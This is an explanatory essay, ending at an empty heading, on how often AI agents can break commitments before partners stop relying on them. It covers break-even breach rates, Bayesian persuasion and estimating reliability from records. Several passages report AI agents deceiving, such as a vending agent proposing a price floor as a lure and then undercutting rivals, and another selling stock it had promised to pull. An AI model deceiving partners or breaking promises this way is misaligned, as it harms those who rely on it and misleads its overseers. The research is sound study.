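# How often can AI agents break their commitments before the commitments become worthless?

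## What is an AI agent's commitment, and when is it worthless?

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf with little supervision, for example by sending messages, placing orders, moving money or writing code. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools. Acting for one party usually means making promises to another. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already run AI negotiators that close supplier deals on binding terms. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart's agents, from the company Pactum, handle payment terms as well as discounts. Some of these promises will fail, and the question is how many can fail before a sensible partner stops relying on the rest.

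Suppose a shop's purchasing agent orders $10,000 of goods and promises the supplier's agent that the shop will pay within 30 days if the goods ship today. Thirty-day terms ("net 30" on an invoice) still dominate corporate trade, as PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) notes, though buyers' and suppliers' agents may eventually bargain over the payment date. The goods cost the supplier $9,000 and the shop can resell them for $12,000, so if all goes well, the supplier earns $1,000 and the shop $2,000. But the supplier has to ship first, and for the next 30 days it has only the shop's promise to pay.

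A *commitment* is a statement by an agent that it will act in a certain way, made so that another party can rely on it. The *partner* is the person or agent who decides whether to rely on it, in this case the supplier's agent. Computer scientists use a more detailed definition. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment with six items: who owes, who is owed, what action, on what condition, within what time, and what would release the debtor. The extra items settle disputes. If the supplier never ships, the condition isn't met and the shop owes nothing. If the shop pays on day 31, it has taken the promised action, but after the deadline.

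Tang and colleagues exclude statements that sound like commitments but only describe an ability, such as "I can pay by bank transfer", or make a suggestion, such as "you could invoice us monthly". They also treat false reports separately. An agent that says "payment sent" when it has sent nothing is misreporting the past, which breaks a commitment only if the agent had also promised to report truthfully.

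A *breach* is any case in which the agent does not do what it committed to, whatever the reason, unless it has been released from the commitment. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the power of release to the party the agent made the promise to, and to anyone authorised by that party or by the operator's policy. If the supplier's agent writes that 60 days is fine, the shop's agent can pay on day 45 without a breach. A message from somebody in the shop's own warehouse saying "don't bother paying that one" does not release the agent, however senior that person is.

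### Three ways to miss the same payment

Day 31 arrives and the money has not. There are at least three stories behind this.

The agent may have lied when it promised to pay. A *deceptive breach* is one the agent already intended, or thought likely, when it made the commitment. A possible example comes from a simulated vending-machine market run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed to its rivals that nobody sell drinks below $2.15. They agreed, and it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes describes the proposal as a lure, which would make the breach deceptive.

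Or the agent changed its mind. It meant to pay, and on day 25 the shop's cash found a better use.

The agent may also fail to pay because it is unable to. Tang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" when it will not run again until the user writes. They call this an empty commitment because nothing in the agent's tools or set-up can carry it out. A commitment is also empty if the agent lacks the right tool, or if the act needs a third person whom the agent cannot direct. A purchasing agent with no scheduler likewise cannot pay on day 30. Other obstacles arise after the agent commits, such as a bank freezing the account. Forgetting also fits here, though imperfectly, because the agent has the means to act and nobody has cancelled anything, but it loses track of the promise. Wei and colleagues measure forgetting separately, so that they don't count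 a forgotten promise as one the agent dropped because of what somebody told it.

An agent that promises to pay when it has no way to do so commits a deceptive breach only if it knows it can't pay. It may not know, because nobody told it. Tang and colleagues observe that deployers almost never tell agents whether they will run again.

The supplier loses $9,000 in all three stories, but its forecast for the next order depends on the cause. If the agent had no scheduler, every 30-day promise it makes will fail until someone installs one, though its promises to pay on the spot are still good. After the repair, the old failure is very weak evidence about future payments. If the agent changed its mind, it is most likely to break a promise when the temptation is greatest, so a $200 order is probably safe and a $50,000 order in a tight month is not. If the agent lied, its behavior is harder to predict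 because it chose when to lie. It may have kept its earlier promises sincerely or to build trust for the lie, and the payment record looks the same either way.

The supplier sees only the missing payment. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) gives the standard reason for defining promises by conduct, which is that an independent observer who has seen the messages can check whether the sender did the task, but can't check what the sender intended without knowing its inner workings. The observer can therefore record a breach without knowing the agent's intent, but needs more evidence to call the breach deceptive.

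Researchers have some ways of finding evidence of what an agent was planning when it made a promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, have each agent write a private plan, make a public announcement, and then act. They count a breach as premeditated if the plan already named the action the agent took instead of the announced one. They also warn that the plan is itself text the model generated and may not reflect the underlying computation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context (the text it had in front of it) at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In the same tests, GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to pull. This was clearly a breach, but the sale alone doesn't show whether it was deceptive, because that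 depends on what the agent was planning when it promised.

Published figures often fail to separate breach from deception. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns each agent an announcement and calls any departure from it a lie. The agents did not choose their announcements, so the announcements did not express their plans, and the 56.6 per cent reported is a rate of breach, not of deception.

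### Counting breaches

The *breach rate* is the share of its commitments that an agent breaks. It depends on whether promises are counted equally or weighted by value. Suppose an agent keeps 99 promises of $1 each and breaks one promise of $1,000. Its breach rate is 1 per cent by count, but about 91 per cent by value, because it has broken $1,000 of the $1,099 it promised. If a second agent breaks the 99 small promises and keeps the large one, its breach rate is 99 per cent by count and 9 per cent by value. Most suppliers would much rather deal with the second agent, but a score that counts promises ranks it far below the first.

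Weighting breaches by the amount of money promised doesn't quite work either. Paying a day late and never paying both break the same $10,000 promise, but never paying does far more harm. Some breaches harm nobody. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* has a category for breaches that raise the agent's own payoff and leave the group no worse off.

An agent's breach rate also depends on what counts as one promise. In the buyer-and-seller example in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019), every accepted offer creates a separate commitment to pay. A shop that orders monthly therefore makes twelve promises a year, and one missed payment gives a breach rate of about 8 per cent. If the annual supply agreement is counted as a single promise, the same missed payment gives a rate of 100 per cent.

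Promises that are not yet due can also make an agent's breach rate look too low. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tracks each commitment from the time it is agreed, after which it may end as discharged, violated, cancelled or released. Suppose an agent has agreed to make 100 payments. It has made 40 and missed 2, its partners have released it from 8, and the other 50 are not due yet. The agent has broken 2 per cent of all its promises but nearly 5 per cent of the 42 it has either kept or broken, and the second figure is the better guide to whether it will keep the next one. An agent whose business is growing fast will always look more reliable on the first figure, because its newest promises have not had time to fail. The paper's scheme also leaves some cases unresolved, since weak evidence that an agent finished a task does not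 by itself prove a violation.

None of these counts is correct for every purpose. A supplier deciding on a $10,000 order wants to look at orders of about that size, on similar terms, and know what share of the promises that have come due were broken. It will rarely have enough such promises to estimate that share well.

### Two meanings of "worthless"

A promise is *not worth relying on* when the partner's expected loss from relying on it exceeds the expected gain. The supplier gains $1,000 if the shop pays and loses $9,000 if it does not. If the agent breaks 5 per cent of such promises, then over a hundred orders the supplier gains $95,000 and loses $45,000, so it should ship. At 20 per cent, it gains $80,000 and loses $180,000, so it should decline, even though the agent still keeps four promises out of five. The *break-even breach rate*, at which relying and declining are worth the same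 to the partner, is 10 per cent in this example.

Whether a commitment is worthless in this sense depends on the partner as much as on the agent. A software vendor might charge the same $10,000 for something that costs $2,000 to supply. If the agent breaks 20 per cent of its commitments, then over a hundred orders the vendor makes $640,000 on those the agent honours and loses $40,000 on the rest, so it should accept every order that the first supplier should refuse.

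A promise is *uninformative* when the agent behaves the same whether or not it promised. Suppose the shop's agent pays 95 per cent of its invoices within 30 days, whether it promised to or said nothing about dates. The supplier should ship, but the promise gives it no additional reason to.

A promise can also be informative but too unreliable to rely on. If an agent pays on time in 40 per cent of cases without a promise and in 80 per cent with one, its promises are very informative but still too unreliable for the supplier to rely on. An agent that always does the opposite of what it announces has a breach rate of 100 per cent, but a partner that has noticed the pattern can predict its behaviour perfectly.

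How many breaches commitments can survive is mainly a question of reliance, but the loss of information also matters because it can reinforce itself. Once partners conclude that an agent's promises do not change its conduct, they stop acting on those promises, and the agent then gains nothing by keeping them.

### Why keep a promise at all?

Game theorists model the supplier's position as the *trust game*, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who then honours or exploits that reliance. If the supplier declines to ship, both sides get nothing. If it ships and the shop pays, the supplier earns $1,000 and the shop earns $2,000. If it ships and the shop does not pay, the shop gains $12,000 and the supplier loses $9,000. If the two will never meet again and no court will help, a shop that cares only about money will not pay. A supplier that expects this will not ship, and the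 two miss out on the $3,000 they could have shared.

A promise does not obviously help, since an agent can make one just as easily whether or not it means to keep it. Messages that are free to send and bind nobody are *cheap talk*. Cheap talk is enough when agents have no reason to mislead each other, as when two delivery agents settle whose truck takes the loading dock at nine o'clock. It is not enough when the sender profits from a false belief, as with the $2.15 price floor. A binding supply contract differs from cheap talk because breaking it has legal consequences. Agents may disagree about which kind of message they are exchanging. *When Agents Lie* finds that some models treat a free, unenforced announcement as binding while others treat it as cheap talk.

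Repeated dealing gives the buyer a reason to pay that it doesn't have in a single game. An agent's *reputation* is how partners expect it to behave, based on its record, and a shop that cheats today may find nobody willing to ship to it tomorrow. The strength of this threat depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round's payoff is worth relative to today's. At 0.9, the $2,000 that the shop would earn on its next order is worth $1,800 now, and the same amount on the order after that is worth $1,620. At 0.5, they are worth $1,000 and $500.

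Cheating on one order brings the shop $10,000 more than paying would. Suppose a single breach ends all future orders, which would otherwise have continued indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost orders are worth $18,000 today, so the shop does better to pay. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth $2,000, so it does better to cheat.

That number is lower when the shop's owner is more impatient, and also when a next round is less likely. If the owner plans to shut the agent down next month, or to relaunch it under a name that no supplier recognises, the threat of lost orders has little force, however patient the owner is.

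## What breach rate makes relying on a promise a losing bet?

Let b be what a partner gains if the agent keeps its promise, and c what the partner loses if the agent breaks it, both compared with declining. If the agent breaks a share q of such promises, relying on one is worth (1 − q)b − qc on average. That comes to zero at the break-even breach rate,

q* = b / (b + c).

If you gain 10 when a promise is kept and lose 90 when it is broken, the break-even breach rate is again 10 per cent, because the ratio of gain to loss is the same as the supplier's $1,000 to $9,000. If the possible loss is 990 instead, the break-even rate is 1 per cent.

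Each breach cancels the gains from c/b kept promises. If each kept promise gains 10, that is nine promises when a breach loses 90 and 99 when it loses 990. At the higher loss, a partner would end up worse off relying even on an agent that keeps 98 of every 100 promises, because it would gain 980 from the kept promises and lose 1,980 from the two breaches, for a net loss of 1,000.

When a seller ships on credit, b is the price minus the cost of the goods and c is the cost of the goods, so b + c is the price and the break-even rate equals the seller's profit margin. That rate is 10 per cent for the supplier and 80 per cent for the software vendor. A grocery wholesaler with a 2 per cent margin loses its whole profit if one invoice in fifty goes unpaid.

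The break-even rate also depends on what the supplier could get by declining. Suppose another buyer would pay $9,400 in cash for the same goods. Shipping to the shop now gains the supplier only $600 over that alternative and risks $9,400, so the break-even rate drops from 10 to 6 per cent, even though the shop's agent is as reliable as before.

The formula also counts every dollar the same, which a small business can't afford to do. If the supplier owns $10,000 in total, including the goods, a paid order raises its wealth to $11,000 and an unpaid one cuts it to $1,000. Economists often model caution by assuming that people care about proportional changes in their wealth, which they measure with its logarithm. Under that assumption, the supplier should decline the order at any breach rate above about 4 per cent. If it owns $20,000, the limit is about 7.5 per cent, and the limit approaches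 10 per cent as the supplier gets richer.

The supplier can only estimate the breach rate, q, but for a single order it can decide using the average of the rates it thinks possible, weighted by their likelihood, at least if it can afford the loss. If it thinks q is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 14 per cent, it can treat q as 8 per cent and ship.

### A loan at 10 per cent

Suppose a lender lends 100 for a year at 10 per cent interest, using money that it borrowed at 4 per cent. If the borrower repays, the lender collects 110, pays back 104 and keeps 6. If the borrower defaults and the lender recovers nothing, it loses 104. The break-even default rate is therefore 6/110, or about 5.5 per cent. If the lender can recover 40 from a defaulter, it loses only 64, and the break-even rate rises to 6/70, or about 8.6 per cent.

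So interest of 10 per cent does not cover a default rate anywhere near 10 per cent. To break even at that default rate with nothing recovered, the lender would have to collect 104/0.9 from each borrower who repays, which means charging about 15.6 per cent interest. Charging more may not work, because higher interest gives borrowers more to gain by defaulting and deters careful borrowers who would have repaid, so the default rate can rise too.

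A small rise in defaults can turn this lender's profit into a loss. Each extra percentage point of defaults costs it 1.10 per loan when it recovers nothing. At a default rate of 4 per cent it makes an average of 1.60 per loan, and at 7 per cent it loses 1.70. Some lenders have failed before defaults reached their break-even rate because their own backers lost confidence.

### Twenty promises in a row

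Many jobs need several promises to hold at once. Suppose a shop's agent is fitting out a new branch and depends on twenty other agents to deliver the permit, wiring, shelving and so on in turn. If each keeps its promise 99 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, all twenty promises hold with probability 0.99 to the power of 20, which is about 82 per cent. For the job to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each agent can break only about 0.26 per cent of its promises, or one in 390.

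When breach rates are small, the acceptable rate for each promise is roughly the failure rate acceptable for the whole job divided by the number of promises in it. If a partner can accept failure in 10 per cent of twenty-step jobs, each step can fail about 0.5 per cent of the time. If the partner can accept only one failed job in a hundred, each agent can break about one promise in 2,000.

Detecting breaches early raises the break-even breach rate, even if the agents are no more reliable. Suppose the fit-out pays $10,000 on completion and each of the twenty agents' steps costs $450, for a total of $9,000. If nobody discovers a breach until the end, the shop's agent has spent the full $9,000 for nothing, and the break-even rate is about 0.53 per cent per step. If every breach is discovered immediately and work stops there, the break-even rate nearly doubles to about 1 per cent, because less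 money is wasted. A failure at step three, for example, wastes only $1,350.

Independence is a strong assumption for AI agents, many of which run on the same few models. Shared failures make a chain more reliable. If the twenty agents always fail together, the job succeeds 99 per cent of the time, not 82. But shared failures also make backups less useful. Two agents that each fail 1 per cent of the time will both fail only once in 10,000 jobs if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if they always fail on the same jobs.

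### How many lies can a report carry?

An agent can also promise to report truthfully, and its partner must decide whether to believe it. Suppose an agent inspects second-hand goods for a marketplace and tells buyers which ones are good. Of every 100 items, 30 are good and 70 are bad. A buyer gains as much from a good item as it loses on a bad one, so it buys only if an item has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. The agent earns a flat commission on every sale.

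If the agent vouches only for good items, it sells 30. If it vouches for everything, it sells none, because the chance that an item is good stays at 30 per cent. It can sell 60 by vouching for all 30 good items and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half the items it vouches for are then good, which is just enough for the buyer. If it vouches for one more bad item, only 30 of 61 are good, or 49 per cent, and sales fall to zero.

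These numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), where the agent is a prosecutor and the buyer is a judge. The prosecutor wants convictions. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of all defendants.

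No other scheme does better. A rational buyer's beliefs that items are good must average out after the report to its belief before the report, which is 30 per cent here. If the agent raises that belief to 50 per cent for some items and lowers it to zero for the rest, the first group can make up at most 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent, of the total. Rejecting a good item would reduce the number of items the agent could vouch for at 50 per cent, so the buyer can be certain that the 40 rejected items are bad.

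The buyer knows how the agent inspects, and buying isn't a mistake, but it gains nothing on average because the 30 bad purchases cancel the 30 good ones. Under honest inspection, it would have kept the whole benefit of the 30 good purchases. Each false endorsement shifts part of that benefit to the agent, and at the limit the agent gets all of it. A partner that still relies on an agent's reports may therefore be gaining nothing from them.

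Whether the false endorsements are breaches depends on what the agent promised. If it promised the truth about each item, half its endorsements break the promise, and that 50 per cent breach rate equals q* when b equals c. If it published a lenient test and followed it, the false endorsements are not breaches.

The allowance shrinks quickly as the loss from a bad item grows relative to the gain from a good one. The buyer can tolerate b/c false endorsements for each true one, where b is the gain and c is the loss. A buyer who gains 10 on a good item and loses 90 on a bad one can tolerate about 3 false endorsements alongside the 30 true ones, so the agent can endorse fewer than 5 per cent of the bad items. If the loss is 990, the agent can endorse only about one bad item in 230.

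Deori and Kulkarni (2024), in *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion*, derive a similar limit for a sender such as an influencer paid to review products. They call it a trust constraint and summarize it as "more truth than untruth" in every message. That summary is right when there are two equally likely possibilities and all mistakes are equally bad. With more possibilities, their condition only requires each message to be true at least as often as any one alternative is, so with three possibilities a message could be true as little as a third of the time. When mistakes do a lot of damage, as in the 10-and-90 case, being true more often than not is far from enough.

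### Holding the agent to its own test

All of this assumes that the agent inspects the way it announced. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of the investigation, but an agent on commission has an incentive to distort its report, because it makes a sale only if it vouches for a bad item.

*Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a credit agency that advises a lender. Half of all borrowers will repay. The lender refuses a loan if the chance of repayment is below 30 per cent, makes a huge loan if repayment is certain, and a small one otherwise. The agency earns 10 for a huge loan and 1 for a small one. It earns the most on average, 5 per borrower, by telling the whole truth. But it earns nothing when it reports a bad borrower and would have earned 1 by staying silent, so the lender has reason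 to doubt that it will report bad borrowers.

Their remedy is to allow only policies that never leave the agency worse off than silence. In this example, the agency would identify some good borrowers as certainly good and group the rest with the bad ones, earning about 3.6 per borrower. It would then have no reason to hide bad news, but it could still earn 10 by calling a bad borrower certainly good. The lender makes huge loans only when it is certain, so it would stop making them if it allowed for even one such lie, which means the tolerable rate of false reports is zero.

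*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) considers a used-car seller whose buyers can't watch the inspections but can count how many cars pass. As before, 30 per cent of the cars are good, and the seller has promised a test that passes all of those and 3 in 7 of the bad ones. Buyers expect 60 per cent of cars to pass, so they would notice if the seller began passing 80 per cent. They wouldn't notice if, out of every hundred cars, the seller failed all 30 good ones and passed 60 bad ones. The seller gets 2 from any sale and values an unsold good car at 1 and an unsold bad one at nothing, so this swap raises its total payoff per hundred cars from 120 to 150. Buyers who foresee this don't buy at all.

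The seller gains from the swap only because it prefers to keep good cars. Lin and Liu contrast the seller with a school that grades its students for employers and gets 2 for placing an able student but 1 for placing a weak one. Swapping able students for weak ones would cut the school's payoff from 90 to 60 per hundred students, so employers can trust its grades as long as they can see how many of each grade it gives. If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on quality, no swap can raise it, so every policy is credible in this sense. An inspection agent on a flat commission has nothing to gain from a swap, so a published pass rate may be enough to keep it to its word if the buyer knows how many good items to expect.

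Counting the results helps less if the agent can choose among several results for the same item. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that commits publicly to one test, then privately runs more and shows only the results it likes. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and showing only some of the results would help the sender, the sender can no longer do as well as it would under full commitment. A software agent that can easily repeat an inspection is likely to be suspected of hiding results, even if it never repeats one.

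### Where credibility gives way

An agent might follow its announced test most of the time and override it occasionally. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, work out how much overriding a partner will tolerate. In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it puts the chance of a good economy at three-quarters or more, nothing if it puts it below a quarter, and 1 in between. The leader publicly orders a report from the central bank. The bank carries out the report as announced with a probability the paper calls credibility. Otherwise, the leader sees the true state of the economy and chooses what the report says. The firm can't tell which happened.

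A leader who chooses the message will always choose the one that brings in the most investment. The firm allows for this, so the leader has to order a franker report to offset the messages the leader will fake. At a credibility of two-thirds, the report has to be completely frank. The bank then announces a good economy whenever the economy is good (half the time) and whenever the economy is bad and the leader interferes (another sixth of the time). Good news is therefore true three times out of four, which is just enough for the firm to make the large investment. Below two-thirds, even a completely frank report isn't enough, and the firm goes back to investing 1 whatever the bank announces.

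| Credibility | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 75 to 100 per cent | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 70 per cent | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 66.7 per cent | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 66.7 per cent | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The leader loses nothing as credibility falls from 100 to 75 per cent. As it falls further, the leader loses a little investment at first, then a quarter of what remains all at once. The firm's profit, however, is highest just before that drop, because the leader has to be most candid then. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust.

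The paper proves that sudden drops can happen whenever the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, not just in this example. Interests conflict here if the sender would sometimes do worse if the truth came out. In every such case, there is some starting belief and some level of credibility at which a tiny further loss of credibility causes a sudden drop. The paper also proves that the drop almost never comes at full credibility, so an agent with a perfect record can usually have a first small lapse without causing one. The drop comes at a lower level of credibility, which depends on the partner's stakes.

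The cutoff is even sharper for the inspection agent. Suppose it vouches for everything whenever it overrides its test. If it overrides 3 times in 7 and is honest the rest of the time, it vouches for 3 in 7 of the bad items, which is the most the buyer will accept. If it overrides less often, it can publish a more lenient test that brings the share of bad items it vouches for up to the same limit. Either way it sells 60 items. Planned leniency and unplanned cheating count towards the same limit, so sales stay at 60 until cheating alone exceeds it, then drop to zero. The collapse therefore can't be predicted from the sales figures. If the buyer needs to be 90 per cent sure, the agent can override its test only about once in 21 times.

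### What students did with the same choice

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested this kind of partial commitment on 384 New York University undergraduates. Each pair had an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour of a drawn ball, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender publicly chose which message to send for each colour. The sender then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan. Depending on the session, the computer used the public plan with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, and otherwise used the secret one. In the 100 per cent sessions, senders had no chance to change the plan. Everybody played 25 rounds, each with a new partner drawn at random, and the analysis uses the last ten.

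In theory, messages are useless below 50 per cent commitment. Above that, the sender can call up to half the blue balls red and the receiver will still guess red. At 80 per cent commitment, blue balls called red in the secret stage count towards that half, so the sender's best public plan is to call only 3 in 8 blue balls red.

In half the sessions, senders could lie freely. In the rest, they could only name the true colour or send a blank message. The table shows the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a perfectly rational receiver. A correlation of 1 means the messages fully reveal the colour, and 0 means they are worthless.

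| | 20 per cent commitment | 80 per cent | 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to lie, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Free to lie, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| True or blank, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| True or blank, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

As predicted, more commitment made free messages more useful and verifiable messages less useful. Most senders also went back on their public plans when they could do so unseen, as a suspicious partner would expect. In the sessions with free messages and 80 per cent commitment, senders' public plans scored 0.43 and their secret revisions scored 0.02.

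But many senders lied more than was in their interest. In about 30 per cent of the strategies in those sessions, the sender called every ball red in both the public plan and the secret one. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness: senders act as if they could not bind themselves, so they give the receiver no reason to believe them. A sender whose public plan is to say red every time should expect the receiver to guess blue. Another 46 per cent of strategies were close to what the theory predicts.

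Ignoring the power to commit has the opposite effect when senders can't lie. The sender then reveals everything, because a receiver will read a blank as blue. This explains much of why preventing lies helped receivers far more than theory predicts. In the last column, theory predicts no difference between the two kinds of message, but the students produced 0.77 against 0.34.

Senders also adjusted too little when receivers needed more certainty. The *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022) adds a treatment with 72 subjects in which the receiver needs to be 75 per cent sure of red. A sender can then call only a sixth of the blue balls red and still be believed, down from a half. In theory, the gap between an ideal receiver's average belief in red when the ball is red and when it is blue should widen from 0.25 to 0.63. The students' messages widened it only from 0.30 to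 0.42.

The receivers also departed from the theory. In the model, a receiver who thinks red and blue equally likely guesses red, as the sender wants. Fréchette and colleagues point to two other experiments in which only about half of receivers did so. A sender facing real receivers therefore does better by staying below the model's limit on false reports. With full commitment and free messages, the best strategy against these students scores 0.60, which means calling about 37 per cent of the blue balls red, instead of 50 per cent.

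The experiment had no sessions between 20 and 80 per cent commitment, so it can't show whether trust falls suddenly at 50 per cent. The receivers' guesses suggest that it would fall gradually for a sender facing many receivers. As a group, they guessed red more often as the evidence for red grew, without a sudden jump, although most receivers had a cut-off of their own and these cut-offs differed. An agent that deals with thousands of buyers would probably lose them gradually as its false reports increased, but an agent with one large customer could lose all its business after one more false report, without knowing beforehand which report would do it.

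## How long a record does a partner need to judge an agent's breach rate?

A supplier with a break-even rate of 10 per cent still has to work out whether the shop's agent breaks its promises more or less often than that. Even if the agent has kept all 30 of its promises so far, its breach rate may not be zero. An agent that breaks 5 per cent of its promises will keep 30 in a row about one time in five.

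The usual approach is to find the highest breach rate at which an agent could still produce a record with no breaches without unusual luck. If an agent breaks a share q of its promises, and each promise is independent of the others, it keeps n in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. This probability falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper limit on the breach rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without a complication.

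Thirty kept promises therefore rule out breach rates above 10 per cent, which is just enough for the supplier. Showing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 kept promises, and a shop that orders monthly would need 25 years to reach that number. If a job can tolerate only one breach in 2,000 promises, the partner needs a record of 6,000 promises without a breach. A single breach raises the upper limit on the breach rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the partner needs about 470 promises instead of 300 to show a rate below 1 per cent.

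An agent with a short, clean record can have a higher upper limit on its breach rate than one with a long record that includes some breaches. An agent that has kept 30 promises out of 30 has an upper limit of 10 per cent, while one that has broken 5 out of 1,000 has a limit of about 1 per cent. The same problem arises in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that reviewers use 3/n for side effects that no trial has recorded, and that this can overstate their frequency.

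Developers can test an AI agent far more often than any supplier can trade with it, but even their trials can be too few to measure rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failure, "but zero is not a rate". Two models with clean records of that length may differ tenfold in how often they fail. The paper proposes altering the model so that it fails more often, counting the failures, and extrapolating back to the original. A trading partner without access to the model can't do this. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), models answered up to a million variations of school mathematics problems. Even when a model made no mistakes, the paper could only conclude that its failure rate was below 0.00053 per cent.

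All these figures apply only if each promise is kept or broken independently of the others. If the same script paid 300 invoices in one month, one fault could have stopped every payment, so the record is closer to a single test than to 300. An update to the agent can also make its old record irrelevant.

### A limit is not a best guess

The supplier can use the 3/n rule to exclude high breach rates. To decide on a single order, it needs the average of the possible breach rates, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and this is usually much lower than 3/n. Suppose it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n kept promises and no breaches, the average is 1/(n + 2), which falls to 10 per cent after only eight promises.

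Another common way of representing "no opinion" gives more weight to very low and very high rates, and its estimate falls to 10 per cent after four commitments without a breach. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that such disagreements matter most when the event has never happened, because there is so little data to settle them. They also point out that both starting points give a 50 per cent chance that the rate is above one half, which hardly anybody believes about a medical risk or a supplier's regular customer.

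They prefer to use what people already know. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent (a substance that makes organs show up on scans) and none has a serious reaction. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the risk. But the old contrast agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients. A doctor who expected the new one to be similar would, after seeing these results, put the risk to the next patient at about 0.02 per cent.

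Using the upper limit in place of a best guess can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-alarm rate were at its 3/n limit, the chance that she had the disorder would be 1.8 per cent. With the rate that Winkler and his co-authors thought most reasonable, it was 5.3 per cent. Similarly, a partner that overestimates how often its monitoring system raises false alarms will take the system's first report of a breach too lightly.

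### What one breach does to a good record

Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent is reliable and breaks 1 per cent of its promises, and a 10 per cent chance that it is bad and breaks 30 per cent. Then the agent breaks a promise. Out of 1,000 such agents, 900 would be reliable, and 9 of those would break the promise. Of the 100 bad agents, 30 would break it. Only 9 of the 39 agents that break the promise are reliable, so the supplier's confidence that its agent is reliable falls from 90 to 23 per cent.

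Each promise the agent keeps after that multiplies the odds that it is reliable by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4. Ten kept promises in a row restore the supplier's confidence to 90 per cent.

After the breach, the supplier expects the agent to break its next promise with a probability of 23 per cent. That is well above the supplier's break-even rate, so it should stop shipping. Six kept promises would bring the expected rate back below 10 per cent, but the supplier won't see them if it stops shipping. Testing the agent with another $10,000 order would cost the supplier about $1,330 on average. A $1,000 order at the same margin would cost about $133, and would work as a test if the agent treats small and large orders alike.

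If the bad agent breaks only 3 per cent of its promises, one breach cuts the supplier's confidence from 90 to 75 per cent, and it takes about 54 kept promises to restore it. The table shows how the answer changes with the bad agent's breach rate. In every row, the reliable agent breaks 1 per cent of its promises and the partner starts out 90 per cent confident.

| Bad agent's breach rate | Confidence after one breach | Kept promises needed to restore it | Expected breach rate on the next promise |
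|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 75 per cent | about 54 | 1.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 47 per cent | about 24 | 5.7 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 23 per cent | about 10 | 23 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9 per cent | about 2 | 82 per cent |

So the same breach can be a reason to carry on or to leave, depending on what kind of bad agent the partner fears. If bad agents are only slightly worse than good ones, a breach is weak evidence against the agent, but each promise it keeps afterwards is also weak evidence in its favor. The number of kept promises in the third column doesn't depend on the partner's initial confidence.

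AI partners don't reliably weigh records in this way. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) had five small open-weight models play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do badly if both try it. Models trained to reason before answering cooperated 53 percentage points more often with partners who had high reputation scores than with partners who had low scores, and the gap was 37 points for ordinary instruction-following models. But *CoopEval* (2026), which tested models in several such games, found that they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history.

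The last row of the table should look wrong, because two kept promises shouldn't reassure a partner that fears fraud. A competent fraudster keeps its promises until there is something worth stealing, rather than breaking 90 per cent of them. If the bad agent keeps ordinary promises as faithfully as the reliable one does, each kept promise multiplies the odds by 1, so no number of them will restore the partner's confidence.

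### A clean record on the wrong promises

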